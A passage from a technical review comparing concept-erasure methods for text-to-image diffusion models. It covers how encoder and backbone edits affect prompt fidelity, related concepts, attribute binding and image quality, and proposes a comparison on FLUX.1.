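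Within DES, the question categories with the smallest spread ratios lost the most on TIFA (a correlation of −0.86), as did those with the least overlap (−0.90). The score for food questions, which had a spread ratio of 0.68, fell from 84.1 to 71.1, while the score for questions about spatial relations fell only from 52.9 to 51.7. These correlations come from only 11 categories of one method and don't prove that squeezing causes the loss.

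Yousaf and colleagues built SAGE by adding two losses to DES. One penalises the encoder if the spread falls below its original value, and the other preserves how similar each prompt is to its 15 nearest neighbours relative to other nearby pairs. SAGE recovered most of what DES had lost on both tests, while the attack success rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. With CLIP, then, much of the drop in prompt fidelity after an encoder edit comes from how developers train the edit. Nobody has shown that the same two losses work on T5, whose output is a long table of token vectors instead of a single vector per prompt.

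### Damage to related concepts

Under the hypothesis, damage to nearby concepts comes mainly from backbone edits. Two studies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can be used to compare backbone and encoder edits, although AdvUnlearn is the only encoder edit in either study.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, grouped by how they are related. The groups include objects that look alike (cat and tiger), painters with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), and pairs often named together (sun and moon). They erased one concept in each group, then prompted the generator for the others, using at least 10 prompts per concept and 10 pictures per prompt.

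Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested erasure on 79 everyday objects in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Each prompt names an object and optionally one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials, as in "a small red wooden car". Since each attribute can also be left out, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They erased an object and checked whether the generator could still draw the rest. They also tested prompts that combine the erased object with another one, such as a wooden bench and a bird, to see whether the bird came out wooden.

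The first two columns of results below come from Amara and colleagues and the last two from Saha and colleagues. All figures are percentages based on a CLIP classifier. Lower is better only in the last column.

| Method | What it changes | Similar objects still drawn | Similar painters still imitated | Other objects still drawn | Attribute moved to the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.0 | 69.0 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
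| UCE | Backbone | 82.7 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| MACE | Backbone | 66.4 | 49.2 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| ESD | Backbone | 65.9 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 64.3 | 27.4 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

AdvUnlearn damaged related concepts about as much as MACE and ESD did, and it damaged the styles of similar painters more. The hypothesis is therefore wrong on this point, at least for CLIP. UCE preserved the most, partly because it erased the least. In the test by Amara and colleagues, the erased object still appeared in 41.8% of pictures.

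The last column shows that a prompt can lose fidelity even if every remaining word keeps its meaning. When the bench disappears, "wooden" has no object to describe, and the backbone's attention for that word moves to the bird. Saha and colleagues likewise found that "large" moved to a doughnut after they erased a couch. A user who asks for several things, only one of them forbidden, would get the others with the wrong attributes.

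Image quality also fell by similar amounts under both kinds of edit. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat", a model trained on human judgements rated pictures of related concepts for visible flaws. The score fell from 87.71 to 72.44 for UCE, 73.50 for MACE and 74.60 for AdvUnlearn. In a separate comparison, 11 people also preferred the original generator's pictures to UCE's for quality, but were closer to neutral on which matched the text better.

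Developers can protect related concepts by listing them during training, but this weakens the erasure somewhat. When Amara and colleagues added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the protected set, pictures of those animals improved, but the erased cat gradually came back. With TEA, erasing more concepts makes the remaining ones less recognisable. After Farashah and colleagues erased one celebrity, a classifier recognised 100 others in 89.7% of pictures, almost exactly the original rate. After they erased ten, the rate fell to 82.6%.

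### Generators with T5 or a decoder LLM

All of these structured tests of composition and related concepts used generators that encode prompts with CLIP. Most used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Saha and colleagues added versions 1.5 and 2.1. No one seems to have erased a concept from a generator that uses T5 or a decoder LLM and then published its results on GenEval, T2I-CompBench or DPG-Bench, which uses long prompts.

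The CLIP-era results may understate how much prompt fidelity erasure can remove. Stable Diffusion 1.4 placed objects correctly in only about 3% of GenEval's position prompts, so erasure could barely lower that score. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image follow prompts much better, so erasure could reduce their fidelity by much more.

Most studies of newer generators still rely on COCO captions. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) introduces CeFlune, which raised measured erasure on Stable Diffusion 3 from 31.42% to 96.83% and lowered the CLIP score only from 25.37 to 24.83. ConceptPrune erased slightly more, but its CLIP score was 9.67 points lower than CeFlune's. *SafeRoPE* (2026) adds a better measure on FLUX.1, in which a vision-language model rates how well each picture matches its caption. But the test uses 1,000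 COCO captions, which are short and rarely ask for lettering or an exact arrangement of objects.

The closest thing to a structured test with T5 used Open-Sora, a video generator with the same kind of T5 encoder as FLUX.1. Fan and colleagues removed nudity from it and measured how often the objects named in ordinary prompts appeared. The original model scored 90.52. EraseAnything++, which edits the backbone, scored 89.43, while SAFREE, which alters T5's vectors during generation, scored 48.48. This is consistent with the hypothesis that changing the text vectors puts fidelity at risk for every prompt. However, it is only one result for SAFREE, reported by a rival group, and SAFREE doesn't retrain the encoder, so TEA might do much better.

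Backbone edits to T5 generators have side effects of their own. When Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used ESD to erase objects from FLUX.1, the edits harmed neighbouring concepts far more than unrelated ones. One would expect this pattern from a backbone edit, although the tests covered single objects and not counts or positions.

FLUX.1 [dev] would suit a direct comparison of the two approaches, because TEA's edited encoders already work in it and EraseAnything++ was designed for it. A researcher could tune both until they leave the same amount of nudity, then run GenEval and DPG-Bench on each edited version and the original. The test should also include prompts that ask for several lines of legible text. Lettering suffered most when Stability AI removed T5, so it would probably be the first ability to show damage from an edit to that encoder.
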